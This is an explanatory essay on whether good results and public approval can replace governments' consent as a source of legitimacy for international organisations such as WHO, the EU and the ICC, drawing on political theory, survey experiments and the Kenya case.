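# Output legitimacy and direct popular support as a substitute for member-state consent in international organisations

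## What are input legitimacy, output legitimacy and member-state consent?

An international organisation is a body with its own staff that governments set up through a treaty or similar agreement. Examples include the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union (EU), though the EU has far more power over its members than most. Governments decide whether to join such a body, which powers to give it, how much to pay and, in practice, whether to do what it asks. They can usually reverse these decisions later. "Member-state consent" is shorthand for all of this agreement.

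Citizens have little direct part in member-state consent, but they may still approve strongly of an international organisation, for example because it ended an epidemic or because they like its leader. Whether their approval could replace their governments' consent depends a good deal on the kind of approval, and political theorists have developed terms to distinguish these kinds.

### How governments create and direct an organisation

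WHO follows the usual pattern. Its *Constitution* entered into force on 7 April 1948 and made it a specialised agency of the United Nations, with the broad objective of "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". Member governments meet in a Health Assembly, a smaller Board does much of the preparation, and a Director-General leads the secretariat, the permanent staff. The Director-General drafts the budget, and the Board passes it on with recommendations. The Assembly then approves it and divides the cost among the members on a scale it sets.

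The secretariat has some independence from the member states. Under Article 37, the Director-General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. This protects their judgement in daily work, such as collecting data, giving advice and drafting proposals, but it does not let them tax anyone or send a medical team into a country whose government has refused it entry.

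The EU's central bodies can do much more alone. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described how they got these powers. Governments negotiate a treaty, every national parliament ratifies it (some countries also hold a referendum), and the treaty may then empower a body to act without asking the governments again. The European Central Bank runs monetary policy this way, and governments have less influence over it than they ever had over a national central bank. The European Court of Justice has interpreted the treaties in ways that went well beyond what the governments intended when they signed. Governments can reverse those interpretations only by amending the treaties unanimously, so their consent can be very hard to withdraw. Scharpf still traced the legitimacy of these powers to the original agreement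 between governments, and through it to the voters and parliaments to whom those governments answer.

Member states control most organisations more tightly. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) write in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that "their design and major actions require the consent of states".

### Having the right to rule and seeming to have it

Suppose an international health organisation runs a vaccination programme in several dozen countries. People might ask who chose the programme, how the staff ran it and how many lives it saved. All three questions bear on whether the programme is legitimate, but "legitimate" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

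Buchanan and Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, by which they mean the right to make rules and to use penalties or benefits to secure compliance. It has sociological, or popular, legitimacy if people widely believe that it has this right. Polls can measure popular legitimacy, but they can't establish whether the health organisation had the right to vaccinate children in a country whose government had refused. An organisation can also have the right to act and still lose public confidence because of a false rumour.

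People's belief in the legitimacy of a political order matters a great deal in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the study of this belief to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that people may believe in an order because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. Weber thought that such belief produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit.

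People can be glad of an organisation's benefits without treating it as legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane explain the difference using "content-independent" reasons, which are reasons to comply with a rule whatever one thinks of that particular rule. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason of this kind. A mother who has her son vaccinated because the vaccine will protect him is acting on the benefit instead. She treats the organisation as legitimate if it rules that scarce doses must go first to a neighbouring country and she accepts the ruling because she thinks the decision was the organisation's to make.

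Scharpf defined legitimacy by this same function. Shared beliefs about legitimacy lead people to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily get away with disobeying. So a policy needs more legitimacy the more it takes from people. Free vaccines that nearly everyone wants need very little, while compulsory vaccination or rationing across borders needs a lot. High approval of free vaccines is therefore rather weak evidence that people would tolerate rationing.

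### Government by the people and for the people

Scharpf's best-known contribution is the distinction between input and output legitimacy, two grounds on which an authority can claim to be legitimate. He drew the distinction in 1970 and restated it in *Governing in Europe* (1999). In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he derived it from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people", and asked why either half should give anyone a moral duty to obey.

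Input legitimacy corresponds to government "by the people". Binding decisions should come from the authentic preferences of the people they bind, who then have reason to obey because the laws are in a sense their own. Output legitimacy corresponds to government "for the people". Decisions should serve the common interest, and people have reason to obey because a government with real powers can deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. In a later text, Scharpf connected the two concepts with the older idea that governments may act as the people's agents, carrying out their wishes, or as their trustees, looking after their interests.

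For the vaccine programme, the input question is whether the people affected, or their chosen representatives, wanted this programme rather than, for instance, clean water. The output question is whether it dealt with the disease. A count of lives saved is not quite enough to settle that, because Scharpf's output side also includes protection against the abuse of power, through individual rights, independent courts and other checks. (Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, likewise rejects equating output legitimacy with effectiveness, and tests it by service to the public interest.) A campaign that saved many lives by forcing injections on an unpopular minority would fail part of the output test. Scharpf saw a standing tension here, since each added check on power also gives someone another chance to block useful action.

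The consent of governments belongs mostly on the input side. Scharpf wrote that rule by consensus has "first-rate credentials" there, and cited the Roman-law maxim that nobody who has consented can complain of a wrong. Consensus is weaker on the output side, because parties with conflicting interests may fail to agree on any effective policy. Consent between governments is also a weak expression of what people want, because governments give it on behalf of citizens who may never have elected them. A dictatorship can sign a treaty on vaccines as validly as a democracy can, but its signature is little evidence of what its population wants.

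The idea that good results might replace consent borrows Scharpf's terms, but Scharpf himself, writing about national democracies, denied that good performance on one dimension could "fully substitute" for failings on another. Even independent central banks and regulators, whose heads are unelected, work under laws that an elected majority could repeal if the bank or regulator stayed in serious conflict with what voters wanted. An international secretariat has only governments above it, with no such electorate.

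Lincoln's remaining phrase is government "of the people". Scharpf argued that a majority can bind a minority only if the two share a "we-identity", enough common feeling for the losers to trust that the winners will take their welfare into account. Citizens of one country often share this identity, but citizens of the several dozen countries in a vaccine programme probably do not. If most of them vote to send the doses elsewhere, those who go without may see no reason to accept the result. For this reason, Scharpf thought the EU could not legitimately escape deadlock by switching from consensus to majority decisions on matters where national interests seriously diverge. Bypassing a government on the strength of public approval looks even harder to defend than outvoting it.

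Other scholars have been more permissive. The political scientist Vivien Schmidt found in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) that writers on the EU often treat input and output legitimacy as complementary, with good policies making up for limited participation. Among theories of legitimacy, this is about the closest to direct support for the substitution claim. However, it treats good policies as a substitute for citizens' participation, not for the consent of governments.

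### The quality of the process

Schmidt argued that input and output legitimacy left out what happens between the two. The terms "input" and "output" came from the systems theory of another political scientist, David Easton, in which citizens' demands and support go into a political system and decisions come out. Easton said little about the stage in between. Schmidt called the quality of that stage throughput legitimacy, and gave it five components: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. She described it as government "with the people", adding to Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people".

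For the vaccine programme, these are questions about how the staff worked, namely whether they published their contracts with the manufacturers, consulted doctors and patients' groups, gave the poorer groups a proper hearing, and had to answer to anyone for side effects. Publishing the contracts would count as transparency, but accountability in Schmidt's sense also requires a forum whose job is to scrutinise what the staff did.

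Schmidt argued that good throughput does not make up for bad results or minimal participation, but that bad throughput damages the other two kinds of legitimacy as well. Excellent procurement rules, for example, do not excuse a vaccine that fails, but if officials took bribes from the manufacturer, people may start to doubt the choice of vaccine and even the figures on lives saved. Schmidt offered this as a theoretical suggestion, illustrated with examples from the EU, and did not test it. If it is right, an organisation that relies on its results for legitimacy cannot repair the damage from a bad process by producing more results.

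### Specific and diffuse support

In works of 1965 and 1975, Easton also drew a distinction that helps explain how long approval lasts. Specific support is satisfaction with particular leaders and what they deliver, while diffuse support is attachment to the institution and its principles. Diffuse support survives unwelcome results, and Easton compared it to a "reservoir of goodwill" that an institution can draw on.

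Parents who approve of the health organisation because measles has disappeared from their town are giving it specific support. Those who think it should keep running vaccination even after a contaminated batch has made children ill are giving it diffuse support. The difference matters because governments can withdraw consent in any year, and a hostile government can wait for a bad year, when specific support will be at its lowest. Past successes will protect the organisation only if they have by then produced diffuse support, which depends less on recent events.

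Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, looked for the reservoir of diffuse support in a German panel survey, which put the same questions to the same people over 29 waves between October 2016 and October 2024. The survey had about 34,000 respondents, and the study used eight measures, ranging from satisfaction with the chancellor to trust in parliament to rejection of dictatorship. Diffuse attitudes were much steadier than specific ones, but satisfaction also affected trust. When people's satisfaction with the chancellor rose or fell by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) from their own usual level, their trust in parliament subsequently moved the same way by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. The effect of trust on satisfaction was about a quarter as large.

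Menzner and Schweizer measured each person's reservoir as their average satisfaction over the previous three waves, and found that people with fuller reservoirs hardly reacted less to a disappointment. For someone with average past satisfaction, a fall of one standard deviation in satisfaction with the chancellor went with a fall of 0.16 in trust in parliament. For someone whose past satisfaction had been one standard deviation higher, trust fell by 0.15. Most of the other comparisons showed no difference, and in a few, people with fuller reservoirs reacted more.

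This evidence covers the institutions of one country, and Germans have known their parliament all their lives. The survey also measured the deepest attitudes badly, since almost everybody claims to reject dictatorship. Still, the test comes close to measuring the effect an international organisation would rely on if it hoped that support built up in good years would last through bad ones. On these figures, satisfaction across three survey waves gives very little protection. Any diffuse support for an international organisation may have to come from something other than a run of good results.

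### Two forms of the substitution claim

The claim that popular support can replace member-state consent has an empirical version and a moral version, and evidence for one does not support the other.

The empirical claim is that popularity can supply the members, money, legal powers and compliance that consent supplies. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), in *Public opinion and international organizations*, distinguish direct effects of public opinion on an organisation from indirect ones that pass through a third party such as a national government. Suppose a government pulls out of the vaccine programme, then rejoins because voters are furious. This effect is indirect, because popularity has produced consent but the organisation still needed the government to sign. For popularity to replace consent in the strict sense, the clinics would have to stay open, with money and staff, while the government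 went on objecting. A weaker but more plausible claim is that a government could keep its formal right to refuse but find it too politically damaging to use.

The empirical form also depends on what people perceive. Dellmuth and Tallberg recount that public opinion researchers turned Scharpf's input and output into procedure and performance, two features of an organisation that might win it support. In their example, WHO might gain support if citizens *perceive* that it prevents epidemics. If the programme saves lives without anyone noticing, its output legitimacy in Scharpf's sense increases but its popularity does not.

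In its moral form, the claim is that good results, or the public's approval of them, can give an organisation the right to act without a government's agreement. Philosophers offer support for both sides. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent", though he allowed that consent could be tacit. Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Locke's view, does not require consent. For Raz, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Parents, for example, have reason to protect their children from measles. If they do that better by following the organisation's vaccination schedule than by working one out themselves, the organisation has some authority over the schedule, whether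 or not anybody agreed to it.

A poll showing ninety per cent approval would not by itself meet either standard. Locke requires consent from each person, including the other ten per cent, and Raz's test depends on whether the schedule protects the children.

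## How could popularity give an organisation power over governments?

When governments consent to an international organisation, they give it a legal mandate, money, staff, premises, the help of national courts and police, and their continued membership. An organisation that relied on popularity instead would need citizens to supply these things themselves or make their governments keep supplying them.

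### What citizens could supply themselves

The legal mandate is the hardest of these to get from the public. The vaccine programme may need the power to inspect a laboratory, or to declare an emergency that binds its members. Such powers come from treaties, which citizens can block but cannot sign. Dellmuth and Tallberg point out that plans for large-scale EU reform have been on hold since voters in several countries rejected new EU treaties and British voters chose to leave. A favourable vote has a more limited effect. After Swiss voters approved membership of the United Nations, the Swiss state still had to join. An organisation that only publishes research needs hardly any mandate, but it also has little power over governments.

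Supporters could help somewhat more with staff and premises. Doctors who admire the vaccine programme might work unpaid in its clinics, and a village might lend it a hall. But the government can still refuse visas to the foreign staff and hold the vaccines at the border. Member governments also control many senior posts. Bowen, Broz and Schneider (2025), in *Domestic Politics and International Organizations*, recall that the United States began obstructing appointments to the WTO's dispute settlement mechanism in 2016 and was still paralysing the organisation when they wrote. Volunteers could not have filled those seats, however many people wanted trade disputes settled.

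Compliance with international organisations depends partly on citizens. Dellmuth and Tallberg consider popular legitimacy particularly important to these organisations because few of them can compel a state to do anything. A programme for children needs no police if parents bring them in willingly. But people can refuse to cooperate, as when they defied WHO's guidelines during the Covid-19 pandemic. A popular organisation would still need officials for things citizens cannot do, such as lowering a tariff, handing over a ministry's files or arresting a suspect whom the government protects.

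Governments have almost complete control over whether their countries remain members of an international organisation. Bowen and colleagues cite a count of nearly 200 voluntary withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. More recently, a mainstream party rather than a populist one took Japan out of the International Whaling Commission in 2019. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse argue that public confidence helps to keep member states engaged, and that without it they may reduce their involvement, set up rival bodies or leave. That is a reason to expect a popular organisation to keep its members' consent for longer.

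This leaves money, where substitution looks most feasible, since people can give it without asking their government.

### Asking the public for money

Dependence on governments for money makes an international organisation vulnerable. *At What Cost?*, a study of public support for international bodies, describes how Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, then the Republican leaders in the US Congress, threatened the United Nations' American funding in 1995. An organisation with millions of private donors would have less to fear from such a threat. Malik and Thorvaldsdottir (2024), in *Are Goodwill Ambassadors Good for Business?*, describe donations from individuals as a significant and growing source of income for international organisations.

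In *The Financial Consequences of International Organization Legitimacy*, Chang, Heinzel and Nielson tested whether people would give more to an organisation because they thought it legitimate. They ran advertisements on Facebook in Brazil, Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom between 21 December 2022 and 3 January 2023. Facebook showed users one of several versions at random, each with a picture of a child and a link to a donation page. The plain version asked people to donate to children in need and linked to the page of UNICEF, the United Nations' children's fund. The other versions named UNICEF and gave a reason to support it. One described it as transparent and independently evaluated, another mentioned its "demonstrated track record" of delivering food, and another stated its purpose of helping children. A parallel set of advertisements did the same for Save the Children,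 a charity that governments do not run.

This early version of the study covers 20,769,988 users, of whom 33,474 clicked on the link, or about one in 620. None of the reasons for supporting UNICEF drew more clicks than the plain request in any of the five countries, and in Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, at least one of them drew significantly fewer. In every country, the plain request also drew more clicks than at least one of the messages about Save the Children. The version published in 2025 adds survey-based experiments and covers over 22 million users in total. Dellmuth and Tallberg summarise its result similarly, saying that appeals to legitimacy had a limited effect on people's willingness or decision to donate.

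The message about delivering food is the closest the experiment comes to an appeal to output legitimacy, and it did not help. But the comparison is slightly unclear because the text of the plain request did not mention UNICEF. Chang and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to give to children in need than when they read that the money will go to UNICEF. This is a problem for an organisation that hopes to turn sympathy for its cause into support for itself.

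The experiment also measured clicks rather than donations, although earlier research in Germany, which Chang and colleagues cite, found that clicks predict the number of donors well and the amount they give badly. The advertiser's unfamiliar name, "Assistance Activities Project", may have put some people off. More importantly, reading one sentence about an organisation's record is very different from having a child cured by it. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that telling strangers about results does not raise money, but much less evidence about people who have benefited from those results themselves.

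Generous donors would replace only the money that governments supply. Even if donors paid for the vaccines and the nurses' wages, the health ministry could still close the clinics.

### Pressure on the organisation and pressure on governments

On Dellmuth and Tallberg's direct pathway, citizens affect an organisation without going through their governments. Nearly all of their examples are of people harming the organisation. Protesters disrupted the WTO's meeting in Seattle in 1999, and crowds protested against the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Prague in 2000 and against the EU in Gothenburg in 2001. Protests, lawsuits and online campaigns can make key people reluctant to support a new policy or force the organisation to spend its time on something else.

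A few thousand protesters can stop a meeting by blocking the streets around it, but it is hard to think of anything supporters could do with the same force, because they cannot make a government attend, vote for a budget or carry out what the meeting decides. Supporters can help an organisation directly mainly through donations and voluntary compliance, both of which have the limits already described.

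In the indirect pathway, citizens choose a national government, and national governments together direct the organisation. If voters care about the organisation, a government that goes against them may lose support in parliament, where other parties will exploit the discontent, and may eventually lose an election. This gives it a reason to consider public opinion when it decides on the organisation's powers, budget and policies. Again, the best-known cases involve public hostility. British Euroscepticism led governments in London to oppose new powers for the EU, and German voters' dislike of bailouts hardened their government's position in the eurozone crisis. In 2016, after intense opposition in Europe, the EU and the United States shelved their negotiations on a transatlantic trade agreement.

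The same logic could also apply when public opinion favours an organisation. If a government fears losing votes by giving the organisation more power, it may also fear losing votes by taking power away. That would be enough to support the weaker form of the substitution claim. Whether a government can safely refuse depends on whose opinions count.

In a mathematical model by Bowen and colleagues, each country's policy is set by a "decisive coalition" of citizens, which might be a president, a majority of voters, or firms that pay for campaigns and lobby ministers. The constitution limits which coalitions are possible. Each member's welfare depends on other countries' policies as well as their own country's, because one country's tariffs or pollution affect people elsewhere. In the model, membership of an international organisation means that the coalition gives some weight to the welfare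 of people abroad. On this account, approval helps an organisation to the extent that the people who approve belong to the decisive coalition. If seven voters in ten like the vaccine programme but a ruling party depends on the other three and on a few rich donors, the programme's popularity may help it very little.

### Do politicians listen?

Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary records whether popularity makes governments more generous. An organisation that does its job well may win both public approval and bigger budgets, without either causing the other. Governments may also praise the organisations they intend to fund, and so make them more popular.

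Experiments get around this by randomly varying what people learn about public opinion and comparing the decisions they then make. Thomas Sommerer and Jonas Tallberg did this with national politicians in *Effects of Popular Legitimacy on International Organizations*, an article for the *Journal of Politics*. Dellmuth and Tallberg report that the politicians considered public opinion when deciding on the authority and resources of international organisations. These correspond to the mandate and the money, two of the things that consent supplies. The finding is the most direct evidence available that the second step of the indirect pathway works.

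However, a politician answering a survey does not have to satisfy a finance minister or a party whip, so opinion could well have less influence on a real budget. In a 2022 book, Sommerer and several co-authors studied real organisations and found much less consistent results. Organisations that faced more public opposition from citizens and states sometimes lost capacity, but in other analyses the relationship between opposition and capacity was positive or depended on circumstances.

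King's College London's *Lobby groups not as impactful as public opinion* describes an experiment on domestic policy by Anne Rasmussen and Simon Otjes. It involved over 2,000 Danish and Dutch politicians, whose work mostly has nothing to do with international organisations. Public opinion influenced them more than the positions of interest groups did. But politicians were more likely to side with a group that shared their ideology, which raised the concern that some groups could persuade like-minded politicians to support policies that voters opposed. An international organisation with broad public approval might therefore still lose a minister's support if interest groups close to that minister dislike it.

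Politicians can also respond only to the public opinion they perceive. Leuphana University's *Climate Protection* (2025) reports a study in which Timur Sevincer and Wilhelm Hofmann found that German politicians underestimated the public's willingness to support effective climate measures. They underestimated it most for the measures that could achieve the most, such as regulating and taxing harmful products. Citizens also underestimated each other's willingness. If ministers misjudge support for international organisations in the same way, a popular organisation may have less influence than its poll numbers would justify, especially over the costly decisions for which it most needs support.

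### Why a majority may not be enough

Some scholars doubt that popularity matters much. In this view, which Dellmuth and Tallberg trace to Robert Dahl and Andrew Moravcsik, among others, citizens take little interest in international organisations and have few ways of holding them to account, so the power and interests of states determine what happens. The survival of unpopular organisations fits this view. *At What Cost?* cites a survey in which only about 26 per cent of respondents trusted the World Bank and 29 per cent the WTO, yet governments have maintained both.

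Dellmuth and Tallberg reply that the public is better informed than this suggests. Citizens on average show medium to high knowledge of global governance in the World Values Survey, and political parties now regularly disagree over membership of international organisations. But Dellmuth and Tallberg's review also cites Koru and Mutz (2025), who questioned the same Americans five times and found that their views of international organisations were stable but rarely distinguished one organisation from another. In an experiment, Republicans thought an invented organisation was more liberal if it was described as international. People who judge all such organisations alike may not give any single one much credit for its work, even if their opinions are firm.

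People who know about an organisation and approve of it may also not vote on that basis. Suppose 1,000 people vote in an election, and 700 of them approve of the vaccine organisation while 300 do not. Most of the approvers feel mildly about it, so the issue decides the votes of only 5 per cent of them, or 35 people. The opponents feel more strongly, and it decides the votes of 20 per cent of them, or 60 people. A government that defies the organisation therefore loses 35 votes and gains 60, even though 70 per cent of voters approve of the organisation.

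These percentages are invented, but the calculation behind them is general. Let *a* be the share of voters who approve, *p* the share of approvers whose vote turns on the issue, and *q* the same share among opponents. Defiance costs the government votes only if

*a* × *p* > (1 − *a*) × *q*.

With *p* at 5 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, defying the organisation loses a government votes overall only if approval exceeds 80 per cent. If approval stays at 70 per cent, *p* has to rise above about 8.6 per cent. In every hundred people, the organisation would therefore need to turn ten of its thirty opponents into mild approvers, or get two or three more of its existing approvers to vote on the issue. The second looks a good deal easier. What matters most to a government is how many approvers would vote on the issue, and the approval ratings that polls usually report don't show this.

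The result could change if some of the 6 opponents already vote for the government, because it gains nothing from pleasing them. If half of them do, defiance wins the government 3 votes and loses it 3.5, assuming that all the approvers it loses had voted for it. Governments also have reasons other than votes for keeping an organisation going. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues (2025), whose work Dellmuth and Tallberg summarise, found that member states defended the IMF in public more often than they blamed it, and attribute this to the damage that blame does to cooperation.

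Defying the organisation may make people care more about the issue. Parents may take the clinics for granted while they are open. If the government shuts them, the share of approvers who vote on the issue might double to 10 per cent, and the government would then lose 7 votes and gain 6. This favours organisations that provide something people would miss at once over those that prevent distant harms. But the government will be deterred only if it foresees this reaction, and the German findings suggest that it may not. A minister who believes that only 55 per cent of voters approve, and who uses the original percentages for how many on each side vote on the issue, expects to lose 2.75 votes and gain 9.

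### Kenya and the International Criminal Court

Kenya had a contest of this kind after 2010. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity. It has no police force, so it depends on member states for arrests, documents and access to witnesses. More than 1,100 people died in the violence that followed Kenya's disputed election of December 2007. Kenya's parliament rejected a bill to set up a special domestic tribunal, and in March 2010 the ICC's judges allowed the prosecutor to open an investigation.

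The Court began with a good deal of public support. In 2010, polls showed that clear majorities of Kenyans favoured trials in The Hague, and few trusted their own courts to convict anyone powerful. That December, the prosecutor named six suspects, including Uhuru Kenyatta, the deputy prime minister, and William Ruto, a prominent politician from the opposite side in 2007. Within about a week, parliament passed a motion calling for Kenya to leave the Court.

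The government then worked against the cases abroad. It won the African Union's backing for a delay, but the United Nations Security Council did not grant one, and the ICC's judges rejected its argument that Kenya could handle the cases itself. At home, Kenyatta and Ruto, whose communities had fought each other a few years before, formed an alliance and presented the Court as a tool of foreign powers that was persecuting both communities. Support for the trials fell over these years and divided sharply by region, staying high in the strongholds of their main rival, Raila Odinga, and low in their own.

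In March 2013, Kenyatta won the presidency with Ruto as his running mate. They took 50.07 per cent of the vote and avoided a run-off by fewer than 10,000 votes. With a margin that small, almost any issue that brought out their supporters could have been decisive, and the prosecutions probably helped unite two formerly hostile groups of voters. Many people who favoured the trials saw the Court as one issue among several, while for many opponents it had become a matter of defending their own leaders.

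The cases then collapsed. The prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, after complaining that the government had failed to hand over records and that witnesses had dropped out. Judges later found that Kenya had not met its duty to cooperate. In April 2016, a majority of the judges ended the case against Ruto because the evidence had become too weak, but they did not acquit him. One of them blamed witness interference and political meddling.

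Kenya is only one country, and its elections depended heavily on ethnic alliances, so Kenyatta might have won without the Court as an issue. He also faced possible imprisonment, which gave him a stronger reason to resist the Court than most presidents would have to resist a vaccine programme. Still, Kenya was a competitive democracy where an international body started with majority approval, and that approval neither secured the government's cooperation nor lasted through the government's campaign against the Court. The Court needed documents and protected witnesses, which ordinary supporters could not provide. Kenya remained a member in these years despite parliament's motions, but its membership was of little use to the prosecutor without the government's cooperation.

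Dellmuth and Tallberg cite falling approval of the ICC across Africa as a threat to its relevance, and link it to demands for an African court instead. In Kenya, politicians, including those in government, did a great deal to cause this fall. A model in which governments respond to their citizens' opinions leaves out the influence governments have on those opinions. Governments usually have far more ways of reaching their citizens than an organisation in The Hague or Geneva does.

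### Where voters cannot remove the government

In an autocracy, the indirect pathway loses its main mechanism. Dellmuth and Tallberg expect it to be strongest in democracies but think it may extend further, since authoritarian leaders too "rule more safely with public opinion on their side". Such a leader has to fear a protest, a strike or a rival within the regime who exploits public anger, and mild approval produces none of these. A supporter of the vaccine programme risks almost nothing by voting for another party but may lose their job or their freedom by joining a banned demonstration, so the share of approvers who would act is likely to be far below the 5 per cent in the example.

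An autocrat has few votes to lose or win by defying the organisation, so the decision depends mainly on the ruler's own interests and those of the people who keep the ruler in power. These people, the "decisive coalition" in Bowen and colleagues' terms, may be a few generals, party officials and business families. They may welcome a foreign body that pays for the country's vaccines, because it frees money for other things. The programme would then be safe for as long as it suited them, whether or not the public liked it.

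A ruler who does worry about opinion has more ways to manage it than an elected government. State television can credit the president for the clinics, or blame the organisation for a shortage the health ministry caused. Polls are less reliable where people are afraid to answer honestly, so neither the ruler nor the organisation may know how popular the organisation is. A regime that allows no independent parties could also see a foreign body with a large following as a threat, in which case greater popularity would make expulsion more likely.

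## Do people support international organisations for their results?

The substitution claim assumes that good results will make an organisation popular, which it must be before it can use public support against a government. People who approve of an organisation do tend to think that it works well, but this proves little, since liking a vaccine programme may lead someone to believe in its results.

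Survey experiments avoid this problem by controlling what respondents learn, as they do in research on national politicians. They provide the best evidence on whether people reward results and whether good results make people care less about how an organisation reaches its decisions.

### How experiments separate results from procedures

Suppose 3,000 people are split at random into three equal groups. One group reads that the vaccine programme has nearly wiped out measles, another reads that it publishes all its decisions, and the third reads nothing. Everyone then rates their confidence in the programme from 0 to 10. Because the split is random, each group should contain about the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, so any sizeable gap between the average ratings must come from what people read.

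In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare two invented organisations whose features vary at random. One might solve most of the important problems but meet in secret, while the other solves few problems but publishes everything. From thousands of comparisons, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to people's confidence in an organisation, averaged over the combinations in which it appears. Respondents have to consider results and procedures together, and researchers can measure the effects of both on the same scale.

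Researchers can never fully separate support for an organisation's procedures from support for its results, because people draw conclusions about one from the other. In Argentina, China and Turkey, researchers told people about reforms that gave developing countries more representation at the IMF. They expected this to raise support by making the IMF seem fairer and by leading people to expect better terms for borrowers, and the answers largely matched these expectations. News about a procedure can therefore affect support partly by changing the results people expect.

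People's stated opinions are also a weak guide to their behaviour. Respondents give up nothing by rating an organisation 7 instead of 6, and they usually give the rating minutes after reading a statement that nobody has contradicted. The researchers do not see whether anyone would change their vote, give money or accept a ruling that went against them. The study of UNICEF advertisements did measure behaviour, and mentioning the organisation's record drew no extra clicks. Dellmuth and Tallberg suggest that organisations may find it harder to change what people do than what they think. So if information about results does not change opinions in an experiment, it is unlikely to change behaviour, and even if it does change opinions, behaviour may stay the same.

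### Which results raise confidence?

The broadest comparison covers three real organisations. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. They asked about the IMF, the United Nations' work on military conflict (in effect, the Security Council) and its work on climate change. Most respondents read one favourable sentence, for example that the IMF responds on time to financial crises, before rating their confidence from 0 to 10. A control group read nothing before giving its ratings.

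The sentences covered six qualities. Three concerned procedures and three concerned results, and within each set one quality was democratic, one was technocratic (a matter of efficiency and expertise) and one was about fairness. Averaged over the three organisations, all six raised confidence by a statistically significant amount:

| Type of quality | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Open decision-making: +0.43 | Better democracy within countries: +0.53 |
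| Technocratic | Efficient decision-making: +0.46 | Effective problem-solving: +0.37 |
| Fair | Equal say in decisions: +0.26 | Equal distribution of benefits: +0.38 |

The three results had an average effect of 0.43 and the three procedures 0.38, so neither group has a clear advantage. Effective problem-solving is the closest of the six to what people usually mean by output legitimacy, but only an equal say had a smaller effect. The result with the largest effect was an improvement in democracy at home, which many people would not count as performance. An effect of 0.53 is about as large as the difference in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF among people who had read nothing.

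Dellmuth and colleagues think these figures understate the effects outside a survey, where people meet the same information repeatedly. They also used only favourable sentences, and people usually react more strongly to bad news. But outside a survey, people also hear critics, forget what they read and doubt an organisation's account of itself, so the true effects could be smaller.

The effects differed widely between organisations and often departed from the averages. For the IMF, every quality except an equal say raised confidence. For the Security Council, only the two democratic qualities did, so telling people that it solved problems effectively had no detectable effect. For the climate body, none of the six made a significant difference. Each of these comparisons used fewer answers than the overall averages, so the experiment could have missed small effects. Even so, it is striking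 that no quality had a significant effect for the climate body, which exists to solve a problem that many people worry about.

Dellmuth and colleagues offer several explanations but could not choose between them. People who want to protect the climate may consider that aim so worthy that they approve of the climate body whatever its results. The IMF has more power over countries than the climate body does, and people may expect more of a powerful organisation. They may also know less about the IMF, so each new fact affects their opinion more. The survey's timing may also have mattered, because it took place less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement, when many people had recently heard a lot about climate negotiations.

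In a separate summary of the experiment, Dellmuth (2019) tentatively attributes the findings to people's existing political beliefs and concludes that reforming a climate organisation is unlikely to make it more popular. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, an organisation's results will affect its support least where people have already taken sides on its cause. This could apply to the vaccine programme in a country where vaccination has become a party issue.

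### Can good results make up for a bad process?

The idea that results can replace a good process can mean either compensation or indifference. With compensation, an organisation loses some approval for deciding in secret but gains at least as much by curing people. With indifference, people who are being cured stop caring whether it decides in secret. Indifference would suit the organisation much better, because it could ignore its procedures for as long as the cures continued.

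Bernauer, Mohrenberg and Koubi (2020) tested whether people care less about process when they expect good results. They ran three survey experiments on air pollution that crosses European borders, in Germany and the United Kingdom, with 3,000 people each. They varied what respondents learned about how countries would reach and carry out an agreement, and about how effective, costly and advantageous it would be. Both process and results affected support, but the prospect of good or bad results hardly changed people's demand for a better process.

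Respondents were less tolerant of poor results when the process was also poor, which fits Schmidt's suggestion that bad throughput damages the other kinds of legitimacy. The findings also count against the idea that good results can simply substitute for a good process, because good results gave almost no protection against complaints about the process, while a good process gave some protection against poor results. An organisation that neglected its procedures while its results were good would have less goodwill left when they worsened.

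In their conjoint experiment, Bernauer and colleagues gave precise figures for the results, such as percentage cuts in pollution, but described the process in more general terms. This probably made the results easier for respondents to compare, so the sizes of the two effects need to be compared with some care. The difference in wording does not explain why people who were promised good results still wanted a good process.

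Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski reached a similar conclusion about city government in *Why it's not just about the outcome*. They tested the "stealth democracy" argument of the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, which holds that most people find political decision-making tedious and want to get involved only when something has gone wrong. If so, procedures should matter little while an authority performs well and much more when it performs badly.

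In a survey experiment, 5,000 people in eight city-regions in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom imagined a commission that would plan and build a new underground line. Each person chose between two versions of the commission three times. Performance had the largest effect. People were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that went over its budget by no more than 10 per cent than one that overspent by 20 to 30 per cent. They also preferred elected members to independent experts or delegates from local governments, and they preferred open proceedings. These preferences were no stronger when the overspending was worse, contrary to the stealth democracy argument.

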